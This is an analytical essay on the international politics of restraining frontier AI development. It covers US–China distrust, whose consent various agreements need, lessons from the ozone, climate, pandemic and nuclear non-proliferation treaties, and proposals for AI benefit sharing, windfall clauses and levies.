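The case for distrust became prominent in September, after Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators on its own, and that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A company can admit evaluators whatever its competitors do, but it is much harder for a company or a country to slow down alone.

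American leaders answered calls for restraint largely by talking about the AI race. Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" the day before his UN speech, and he promised to keep the American lead over China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the country must not fall behind. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

These statements don't quite show a commitment problem, though they are often taken as proof of one. A government that simply wanted to win would talk the same way, and would refuse a limit even if it could monitor every Chinese data centre. A conditional offer, such as a promise to slow down if China accepted inspection, would suggest that the obstacle was distrust, but none of these three officials made one.

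By Fearon's test, governments with a commitment problem should also be working hard on ways to monitor a deal. The countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian declaration want to explore verification, but they don't build the leading models. The United States and China have arranged to tell each other about accidents, but their understanding on military AI has no published means of checking it. Perhaps they think monitoring is hopeless, or perhaps neither wants a limit enough to work on it. Technical work on verification by the two governments would be the best evidence that distrust is holding them back.

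Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow at present. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both can expect a better bargaining position later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks confidence in the American lead gives Trump more room to approve talks, but he considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

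### Whose consent each agreement needs

Developing countries' demands can stop an agreement only if it needs those countries, and that depends on the kind of agreement.

| Agreement | Consent it needs | If most of the Global South refused |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | United States and China | No effect |
| Limit on frontier development | United States, China and, in practice, their leading developers | Little effect at first, more as time passes |
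| Fund for access and capacity | Those who supply the money, chips and models | The fund would lose most of its recipients |
| Universal treaty | Most UN members, including the leading states | No universal treaty |

A limit on frontier development can start with very few parties. In early 2025, the United States had 75% of known AI supercomputer performance, while all countries other than the United States and China had 10% combined. If the United States and China froze their capacity while the rest doubled theirs every nine months, as the leading systems had been doing, the rest would together need about 26 months to match the frozen American total. They would probably need longer, because they would have to pool all their machines and keep buying chips designed in the United States. But a single dangerous training run needs far less than a country's whole stock of chips.

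The leading countries could pause for a year or so without the consent of most others. A lasting limit would have to include any state approaching the frontier, or else deny it chips. India would probably matter sooner than most because it plans to build its own models.

Countries that host data centres also have some leverage. A company under a national limit might move its training to Brazil or Malaysia, and the host could welcome the business. The United States could respond with licensing requirements like those in the November rules, under which an exporter needs a licence from Washington whatever the host wants. But those rules exempt American companies, so a limit on frontier development would have to apply to those companies wherever they train.

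China could also bring developing countries' demands into a negotiation they were not part of. It presents itself as their partner, and it might refuse a freeze unless the deal also guaranteed them access to AI. Their demands could then delay an agreement between the leaders. But China would still be the one refusing, and it could drop the condition if the United States offered something it wanted more.

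Disputes over who gains and who pays could well decide whether nearly every state would join an AI treaty. A text that restricted AI without providing access to the technology would give much of the Global South little reason to sign. The Group of 77 has 134 members, more than two thirds of the General Assembly, so developing countries that voted together could also pass or defeat any resolution on AI there.

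However, a majority in the Assembly cannot supply chips or money. For example, the United States could not stop the Assembly from voting to appoint the panel's members, but the panel cannot oblige the United States to do anything. A treaty with generous access would need the agreement of American companies and their government as much as a freeze would. Developing countries could probably block a universal treaty but could not block a short freeze, whereas the United States could block either.

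All this concerns power, not fairness. If the leaders imposed a limit without asking anyone else, a poor country with no means of stopping them might still lose a medicine or a decade of faster growth.

### When doubt serves an interest

This reading of the episodes relies on the reasons governments gave in public, and a government may choose a reason because it sounds better than another. It is easier to tell the General Assembly that a danger is imaginary than to admit that you accept the danger for everyone because your own firms stand to profit. Doubt about the science is also easy to maintain, since experts disagree about the long-term risks and a sceptic can always ask for more evidence.

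American officials tend to stress the danger of AI when they argue for keeping a lead over China and to play it down when others propose restraint. We would expect this pattern if their view of the risk followed from their wish to lead. They may still be sincere, because someone can believe both that a hostile state with powerful AI is a threat and that AI escaping human control is a fantasy. But if the wish to lead does come first, Washington would respond to a more alarming report from the panel by finding another objection, and it already has one in its rejection of UN authority.

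Other governments also have interests behind their stated reasons. In 2025 reporters asked whether Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement to please Washington, and the British government denied it. China's appeals for equal access to AI may reflect concern for poorer countries, its wish to end American export controls, or both. A developing country that calls a pause unfair may have a real complaint, or it may be demanding more than it would accept because it expects to bargain.

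Governments find it harder to disguise their motives in chip policy. Bessent says that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Chinese firms have ordered few of them while they try to build their own. In a November interview with Fox News, Trump suggested that the United States could sell China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If the United States were worried that Chinese developers might lose control of a powerful system, waiting until better chips existed would not make a Blackwell chip any safer to sell. The delay makes sense mainly as a way to stay ahead of China, so a scientific panel's estimate of the danger would give Washington no reason to shorten it.

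## Comparison with treaties on ozone, climate and pandemics

Governments have negotiated over AI for too few years to show what happens when the evidence improves or when someone offers to pay. The older negotiations over ozone, climate and pandemics have lasted long enough. On ozone, the evidence improved before the money came, which helps to separate their effects. On climate, governments kept arguing about who should pay even as the evidence improved. On pandemics, nearly all governments accept the danger, but the terms of the exchange have changed. Other things changed too in all three cases, so none of them isolates the effect of a single factor.

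### Ozone: a treaty before the science was settled

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the layer of ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in this layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

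The evidence in 1987 was weaker than the treaty's later reputation suggests. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that models at the time predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Nobody had evidence that more ultraviolet radiation was reaching the ground, and the few measurements available showed a decrease. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes.

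CFC producers stressed these doubts. DuPont, the largest, told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In March 1988, scientists showed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole, and DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making them. DuPont was also well placed to sell the replacements, so the evidence may not have been its only reason.

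Governments could sign early because the first cuts were modest and the treaty was easy to revise. The parties agreed to review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if the United States acted alone. Governments signed this treaty despite scientific uncertainty, but they might not have signed an expensive one on the same evidence.

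### Whether evidence or money brought in China and India

The Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year grace period if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* explains that they needed time to obtain funds and introduce alternative technologies. At that limit, a country of a billion people could use 300,000 tonnes a year, while the whole world produced about a million tonnes. China and India could therefore have undone much of what the other countries achieved, but neither joined on these terms.

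In June 1990 the parties met in London. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that 53 nations, driven by new evidence of a widening ozone hole, agreed to ban the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000 instead of halving them. They also set up a fund of up to $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States, to help developing countries switch. This Multilateral Fund covers the extra cost of using a substitute, such as the cost of refitting a refrigerator factory.

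The donors made $80 million of the $240 million conditional on China and India joining. Britain offered at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that the fund began work on 1 January 1991 and that 13 developing countries had joined since London. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

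The timing suggests that payment explains why both countries joined. They stayed out for more than two years after the evidence became strong, and joined soon after the money became available. Zhao and Ortolano conclude in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the fund played a key role in China's decision to ratify. They add that China's wish to appear responsible and its main implementing agency's interest in gaining authority also influenced what China did under the treaty. Pfluger (2010) attributes the treaty's success to the negotiations that produced the fund and the rules on technology transfer, in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*.

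From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol had to ban imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they could later restrict products containing CFCs. A country that hoped to export refrigerators therefore had a reason to join even without the fund. The ban and the fund took effect within about a year of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to countries' decisions to join.

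Cost was probably the main obstacle for China and India between 1988 and 1990. But the evidence mattered to the rich countries that paid, because they would have had little reason to finance a phase-out if they had thought CFCs were harmless. A scientific panel might similarly help an AI agreement by persuading the states most worried about AI to pay others to agree, even if it did not change the recipients' minds.

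*The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reported that India had received just over $10 million by 1995, although it had expected the fund to spend about $2 billion on its phase-out. By the end of the 1990s, the fund had disbursed about $900 million to all developing countries combined. India had already joined, so it could no longer threaten to refuse to sign. The London amendments gave it some protection, because they stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the promised money and technology. A country that did not receive them could notify the other parties that it could not comply.

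A similar rule would be harder to apply to limits on AI development. If a donor stopped paying, a refrigerator factory could go back to using CFCs for a year without much lasting damage to the ozone layer, but a state that resumed frontier training for a year might build a system that nobody could later withdraw.

### Climate: more agreement on the science, the same dispute over money

The IPCC has come closer than any AI panel to giving governments a shared assessment. In 1995 it reported that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2021 it said it was unequivocal that humans had warmed the climate, in a summary that governments had approved line by line.

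But governments kept arguing about finance. In 2009 rich countries promised to raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and according to the OECD they first met that goal in 2022. In 2024 governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, after developing countries called for $1.3 trillion.

Governments also disagree about responsibility for climate change. The United States has emitted about a quarter of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since industrialisation, but China now emits more than twice as much each year as the United States. Both governments could accept these figures and still disagree about whether past or present emissions should determine who pays, and more research on emissions would not settle that disagreement.

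However, the climate case does not show what happens when all parties share a full risk assessment. The IPCC has removed most of the doubt about the cause of warming, but much less of the doubt about its severity. Its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5–4.5°C in 1990 and again in 2013, and narrowed to 2.5–4°C only in 2021. In the threshold experiments framed around climate, doubt about where disaster begins was enough to make cooperation collapse, so uncertainty could still be the main obstacle here. Some leaders also reject the scientists' findings, as Trump did at the General Assembly. And while the science improved, solar panels and batteries became far cheaper, which lowered the cost of acting.

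### Free-riding or conflict within countries

Political scientists have long explained weak climate policy by free-riding. Every country benefits when any country cuts emissions, so each would prefer that others make the cuts. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) argued that the evidence for this explanation is weak compared with its influence. It reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites, and found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, whether or not a treaty deals with free-riding.

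They argue instead that climate politics is mainly a conflict within each country between those who gain from a policy and those who lose. Australia fits this view. It introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, though little had changed abroad. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 seems to fit too. The United States rejected it in 2001, yet the European Union and Japan ratified it the following year.

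Aklin and Mildenberger also claimed, more cautiously, that the free-riding and distributive explanations often predict the same observations. If so, the record cannot support one over the other, and they are mainly arguing that scholars have relied on the free-riding explanation without good evidence.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected that the tests were uninformative even about free-riding. They read the original article as assuming that a collective-action model implies that countries will reciprocate each other's policies and will do nothing unless a treaty limits free-riding. They argued that standard models imply neither prediction.

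An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two countries each gain 12*A* − *A*²/2 from their combined cuts *A*, and each pays *a*²/2 for its own cuts *a*.

| Situation | Cuts by each country | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, each does what is best for itself | 4 | 56 |
| Best joint plan | 4.8 | 57.6 |
| One keeps to the plan, the other does what is best for itself | 4.8 and 3.6 | 54.0 and 59.0 |

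Both countries make substantial cuts without a treaty, because each gains from its own efforts. Each still has an incentive to free-ride, since it would do better by cutting 3.6 while the other cuts 4.8. If one country stops cutting, the other raises its cuts from 4 to 6, because the next unit is then worth more. The European Union's decision to go ahead without the United States is therefore consistent with this model.

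The standard account can be tested. Melnick, a political scientist who challenges it, notes that if countries free-ride, their efforts should move in opposite directions. Evidence that countries usually copy one another's policies would count against the simple version of the account. So would evidence that they ignore one another, but the example shows that countries can react only partly to what others do, which is hard to detect among all the other reasons for a policy.

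Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained their position in *Reply: The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Their critics have shown that the observed behaviour is compatible with free-riding, but not that free-riding caused it. Distributive conflict remains a plausible explanation, though nobody has established that it is the better one.

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2020) suggests a clearer way to distinguish the explanations. A free-rider wants other countries to cut emissions, while an owner of oil fields wants nobody to cut them, because cuts anywhere lower the value of the oil. The article cites Saudi Arabia's persistent efforts to undermine the IPCC report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free-rider would have welcomed a report that encouraged other countries to act.

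The same test could be useful for AI. A firm that is free-riding or racing would welcome a pause by its rivals. A chipmaker that sells to all of these firms would oppose a pause by any of them, even if it were perfectly verified. Inspection would not overcome the chipmaker's opposition, but compensation might.

In the article's account, policy also changes the balance of power at home. Owners with valuable assets have more money for lobbying, and governments hesitate to damage large industries. The five largest private oil companies spent more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. A policy that shrinks an industry also shrinks opposition to the policy, while delay lets both the industry and the opposition grow. By this reasoning, the more firms invest in data centres, the harder it becomes for their governments to agree to restraint, regardless of how estimates of the risk change.

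This evidence supports a narrower conclusion about distribution than speeches at the UN suggest. Aklin and Mildenberger write mainly about conflict within countries, such as between coal miners and wind farm owners. They could be right about that even if disputes between rich and poor countries mattered little.

### How disputes over distribution entered the IPCC

Governments cannot always settle the facts before dividing the costs, because some of what an expert panel reports directly affects the division. In 1995, a chapter of the IPCC's second assessment estimated the damage from climate change in money. A team of economists led by David Pearce valued deaths by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. People in poor countries can pay less, so in the underlying studies a death in a rich country was valued at least ten times as highly as one in a poor country.

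The method of valuing deaths can change the total loss a great deal. Suppose that warming kills 10,000 people in rich countries and 90,000 in poor ones. At $1 million for each rich-country death and $100,000 for each poor-country death, the loss is $19 billion. At $1 million for every death, it is $100 billion, which makes a much stronger case for expensive emissions cuts by rich countries.

Campaigners and developing countries protested, but Pearce's team declined to change the chapter. Governments added a statement to the summary for policymakers that there was no consensus on how to value lives or add them up across countries. The economists could reasonably say that they had reported what people were willing to pay, but no survey could settle the ethical question of whether willingness to pay should measure the seriousness of a death.

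A second dispute arose in April 2014, when governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. The draft included figures that grouped countries by income and showed each group's share of the recent growth in emissions. Several middle-income countries objected, and the governments removed the figures from the summary. The figures remained in the longer report, so the objection was almost entirely to how the summary presented the data.

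The grouping mattered because talks were due in Paris the next year. The 1992 climate convention listed the rich countries with special duties, and the list did not include China or Brazil. A chart showing rapid growth in emissions among upper-middle-income countries would have strengthened the case for a new list. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had also cut about three quarters of his part of the summary.

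The UN's AI panel is protected from this kind of pressure because no government approves its findings. It could publish American and Chinese shares of computing power in its summary even if both governments disliked them. The disadvantage is that governments can disregard findings they have not endorsed. An official who has accepted an IPCC summary line by line will find it awkward to deny it at the next negotiation.

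Even an independent panel could repeat the 1995 problem. If its members added up the economic damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks, a bank failure in New York would count for far more than the collapse of a clinic network in Malawi. They could instead report deaths, job losses and lost income separately and leave governments to weigh them. The panel would then avoid the dispute, but governments would still face it when deciding which systems to restrict.

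### Pandemics: samples in return for vaccines

Vaccine makers need recent samples of a virus, or at least its genetic sequence. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a 2026 review of national rules on sharing pathogens, traces the main system for sharing influenza viruses to a network established in 1952 and coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO). Laboratories in many countries sent it viruses, largely without conditions.

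In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that experts feared could start a pandemic. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), it did so because an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and the WHO had acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia argued that poor countries gave viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines.

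Indonesia knew H5N1 was dangerous, since the virus had hit it hard. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give $18 million to six countries, including Indonesia, for vaccine factories and a stockpile, but this did not end the standoff over sharing virus samples. In May the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, passed a resolution asking the organisation to devise fairer arrangements. According to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, Indonesia resumed some sharing in September 2007, but the basic dispute remained unresolved.

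Indonesia based its refusal on a claim of sovereignty borrowed from the Convention on Biological Diversity, under which countries control their genetic resources and can set terms for access. Fidler thought the analogy was poor, because the convention protects resources that people have conserved and cultivated, while governments want to eradicate bird flu. The South Centre's demand that governments treat training data as a "sovereign resource" rests on a similar idea, though people did create the training data.

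The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. According to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, vaccine makers that receive virus samples sign contracts with the WHO. They typically agree to give the WHO at least 10% of their vaccine output during a pandemic, or to reserve that much at affordable prices. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* reports that after 15 years the WHO had 17 such agreements, covering about 11% of expected world production. These promises remain untested because the last influenza pandemic ended in 2010.

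The framework did not cover coronaviruses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, African countries shared samples and sequence data quickly but waited a long time for vaccines, tests and treatments (Evaborhene 2026, *Africa's Critical Role in Shaping and Implementing the Pandemic Agreement's PABS Annex*). In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement. Governments postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

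Negotiators had already settled a good deal in Article 12 of the pandemic agreement. *Beyond frictionless access* (Shao, 2026) lists a target of 20% of real-time production for the WHO during a pandemic emergency, legally binding contracts with participating manufacturers, and rules for tracing how companies use the pathogen material. Negotiators still had to decide who must sign a contract, when, and on what terms.

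Negotiators missed their first deadline. On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year, and in July they considered two models. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, explains that under the African countries' "federated" model, the countries that supply pathogens would keep control of the material and raw data. Under the European Union's "hybrid" model, existing laboratories and databases would carry on under common rules, with several routes to access. In both, the WHO would coordinate a network of laboratories, and a permanent identifier would allow a sample and its sequence to be traced from one user to the next.

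Accounts of the dispute over contracts differ. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reported in September that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke wanted standard contracts with drug companies, and that the European Union opposed such contracts. But Buder writes that both models include binding contracts. The disagreement seems to be about timing and detail. More than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts that would apply from the moment of access. The European Union and other industrialised countries feared that obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users out of the system.

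That objection is partly empirical, since researchers could study whether and how much registration and contracts delay vaccine development. Shao proposes a compromise in which scientists keep rapid access for public-health work and non-commercial research, and obligations begin when a company uses the material to develop a product. This should largely address Europe's concern if it is really about delay. If Europe still objected, the more likely reason would be the cost to its drug companies.

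Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, answered the complaint that they were being too transactional by saying, "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to." The group has good reason to prefer a contract to a promise of solidarity. A country loses its bargaining power as soon as it hands over a sample, but the vaccine arrives months later, when every government wants it. A 20% share that companies have a 40% chance of delivering is worth 8% on average, less than a 10% share with a 90% chance, which is worth 9%. The dispute is therefore about both how much each side gets and whether promises will be kept, and the contracts are meant to settle both.

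By November the mood had improved. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported significant progress on both access and benefits at the ninth round of talks, but no final text. Three more rounds are due in January, February and March 2027. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments again promised to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly.

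The pandemic agreement is the best of the three cases for the claim that disputes over distribution can hold up an agreement after the parties accept the danger. But other factors could also explain the delay. The United States has left the WHO, so the most important home of drug companies is outside the talks. Negotiators also disagree about some questions close to the facts, such as which pathogens count as having pandemic potential. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026) lists risk assessment among the open points in that definition. Disputes over distribution have also delayed this agreement without defeating it. The influenza framework took about four years from Indonesia's refusal, and the annex may take less.

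### Leverage that depends on being the only source

A supplier can set terms only if buyers cannot go elsewhere. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that pathogen samples meet this condition, because several countries may have the same virus and may share it freely. In 2016, Brazilian law impeded foreign researchers' access to Zika samples. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, negotiations over access became redundant when the virus spread to Puerto Rico, where American scientists could obtain it easily. Genetic sequences are even easier to share than samples. In January 2020, companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines from a sequence that Chinese scientists had published.

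Love would attach the obligation to the product instead. Governments already decide which vaccines companies may sell, so they could require benefit-sharing as a condition of authorisation without proving which sample a company had used. He adds that this would leave scientists free to share information.

As a bargaining chip, training data has the same weakness, and developers can rarely trace what a single country's data contributed to a model. Access to customers may work better, but only for countries that act together. If a developer earns $10 million a year in a small country, it will leave if that country demands $15 million worth of free access. If twenty such countries make a joint demand that costs $100 million, the developer would lose $200 million by leaving, so it has a reason to accept. But each country would be tempted to make its own cheaper deal with the developer.

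### What carries over to AI

The four problems differ most in what a state would have to give up.

| Problem | What a state gives up | What happens if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A group of chemicals with affordable substitutes | It loses some trade, and its emissions harm everyone |
| Climate | Fuels used throughout the economy | It saves money, and its emissions harm everyone |
| Pandemic samples | Control over samples and sequence data | Others may find the pathogen elsewhere |
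| Frontier AI | A possible source of economic and military power | It may overtake the states that hold back |

People sometimes attribute the success on ozone to the small number of CFC producers. Frontier AI development also depends on a few companies. Parties to an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, much as the ozone parties refused to trade CFCs with them. But CFC producers could sell substitutes to their existing customers. AI firms could keep selling existing models during a pause, though the market values these firms largely for what they might build next.

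The scale of compensation also differs. The Multilateral Fund started with at most $80 million a year, or about $190 million in 2024 dollars. Four American companies spent $104 billion on AI data centres in 2024, more than 500 times as much. A fund modelled on the ozone one might win poor countries' support for a universal treaty by paying for access, training and electricity, but it would be far too small to compensate the leading firms for a pause.

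Under the ozone treaty, rich countries paid poor ones to give up chemicals that the rich were also giving up. With a limit on frontier AI, payments would often have to go the other way, because the United States would give up the most and is richer than almost any country that might compensate it. China could offer trade concessions or accept limits of its own, but poor countries would have little to pay with, and their people might have as much to lose from a catastrophe as Americans do.

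AI agreements could adopt the ozone treaty's gradual approach. Governments began with modest cuts in 1987, reviewed the evidence and moved to a full phase-out within three years. For AI, they could begin with incident reporting and pre-release testing, and agree in advance when to consider tighter limits. A review every four years would be too slow, because the performance of leading AI computing systems was doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would increase about 40-fold between reviews.

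The ozone, climate and pandemic treaties are least useful for understanding rivalry between states. A country that gave up CFCs became no weaker than its neighbours, and a government that shares a virus sample does not usually fear that the recipient will dominate it. The three cases are therefore better guides to how AI's benefits might reach poorer countries than to whether the United States and China would both hold back on AI. The nuclear bargain, in which most states agreed to go without nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear technology, is a closer parallel to the problem of mutual restraint.

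## Proposals to share the gains or pay for restraint

Most proposals to trade access to AI for restraint borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has since joined, but it is much less clear that this promise persuaded them to.

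### What the nuclear bargain bought

The treaty did not require countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to give up their weapons on joining. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, which would eventually end the inequality between the five and everyone else.

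India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its governments objected that five countries could keep their arsenals with no deadline for giving them up, while the rest submitted to inspection. Jaswant Singh, who later became foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. Cheaper reactors would not have met this objection. India also had a military reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964.

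In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Access to civilian nuclear technology, promised in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably explains a small part of that. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, so most members got little more from Article IV than help with medicine and farming. Many never had the means to build a bomb and welcomed their neighbours' promise not to build one. West Germany and Japan relied on American military protection, and American pressure helped to end weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan.

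Access to civilian nuclear technology sometimes helped countries develop nuclear explosives. The device that India exploded in 1974 contained plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. But Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had rarely gone on to build weapons, partly because they had more to lose from sanctions.

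The reward also became less exclusive in 2008, when the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell civilian technology to India, which had neither signed the treaty nor given up its weapons. Disarmament has also been slow. The world's arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and still hold about 12,000.

The NPT initially required little of the leading powers beyond not passing on nuclear weapons. An equivalent AI treaty would let the United States and China go on building frontier systems while other countries promised not to, in return for access. That might keep the number of frontier developers small, but it is a poor model for a pause, which would have to bind the leading powers first.

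### Access in return for safety rules

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways of sharing AI's benefits by what the leading states or their companies provide: the ingredients of AI (chips, data and technical training), the use of finished systems, or money. Any of these could be ordinary aid. They become a reward for restraint if the supplier offers them only to countries that follow common safety rules and cuts off those that don't.

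Chips are of limited use to a country without engineers, so a donor may have to provide several resources at once. Access to finished systems is simpler to share but still expensive for the recipients. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft vary their prices by country, and AI companies could do the same. Dennis and colleagues found no leading developer that did so, though OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan in India. However, customers in rich countries may disguise their location to get the lower prices.

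In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed a fuller bargain called Chips for Peace, after Atoms for Peace, the programme of civilian nuclear cooperation that President Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953. The United States and its allies would each regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems widely, and keep high-risk models away from states outside the alliance. Together they could use export controls against outsiders. The leading AI states would commit to more than the nuclear powers did under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). But if China stayed out, it would be the main target of the export controls and would have good reason to see the alliance as containment.

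Benefit sharing might also persuade a country not to start a risky project of its own. Suppose a follower has a 10% chance of winning a race worth 100 and must spend 6 to enter, so its expected gain is 4. A promised share worth 5 would keep it out if it fully trusted the leader to pay. If it saw only a 70% chance of payment, the promise would be worth 3.5 and the follower would enter. Sharing technology instead could make entering more attractive. If the technology raised the follower's chance of winning to 15%, its expected gain from entering would rise to 9. Dennis and colleagues cite formal work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing can intensify a race in this way.

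### Windfalls, token taxes and funds

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020. A developer would sign a contract, which courts could enforce, to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinary, for example more than 1% of world output. Developers should find it easy to sign while such profits look unlikely. Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a firm owes 20% of any profit above 1% of that. A firm with a profit of $900 billion would pay nothing, and one with $1.5 trillion would pay $100 billion.

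*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the clause as an example of deliberate redistribution, in contrast to benefits that spread through markets. The clause is badly timed as a payment for restraint, because it pays out only if the risky advance succeeds, and a pause might prevent the profits. A country that expects a share therefore has a reason to want development to continue.

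A tax on AI use would bring in money sooner. Developers commonly charge by the token, a small unit of text that models process. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to the bill, which would go to the government of the country where the customer is. That government would not have to promise restraint in return. The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's figures. If its technical audit failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and it would examine the model's internal workings only as a last resort.

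This would give poor countries a little revenue from foreign companies. In a country of 20 million people where 400,000 pay $240 a year for AI, a 10% tax would raise $9.6 million, or $0.48 a head. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, which would leave much of the market untaxed. Developers might also pass the tax on to customers, making AI more expensive in countries that already use little of it. A single rate would fall more heavily on speakers of languages that need more tokens for the same sentence, so Irwin and colleagues want separate rates.

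Powerful governments can also resist such taxes. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country acting alone would have much less chance of keeping such a tax.

An international fund could send money where the need is greatest, regardless of where people use AI. Dennis and colleagues suggest one financed by developers, leading states and philanthropists, and cite precedents such as Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines. Guterres's proposed fund would be similar. A fund's board can set conditions and stop paying recipients that break them, but it can't force donors to contribute. Existing public commitments are small. For example, between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export credit agency authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

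### How much a levy would raise

A 1% levy on $100 billion of yearly AI revenue would raise $1 billion, or about $0.17 per person for six billion people. Revenue of that size is realistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which would be more than $46 billion over a year.

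A transfer of seventeen cents would not change anyone's life or any government's vote. The table shows how much AI revenue larger transfers would require. It uses the old ChatGPT price of $240 a year and the figure of nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty that Dennis and colleagues cite.

| What the money would buy each year | Cost | AI revenue needed with a 1% levy | With a 10% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
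| A subscription for 10 million teachers and health workers | $2.4 billion | $240 billion | $24 billion |
| $10 for each of six billion people | $60 billion | $6 trillion | $600 billion |
| $100 for each of 700 million people in extreme poverty | $70 billion | $7 trillion | $700 billion |

A levy on the revenue that AI companies already earn, or soon will, could pay for a well-chosen programme. It could give everyone a noticeable income only if the rate were high or AI revenue became a large part of the world economy, since $6 trillion is about a twentieth of world output.

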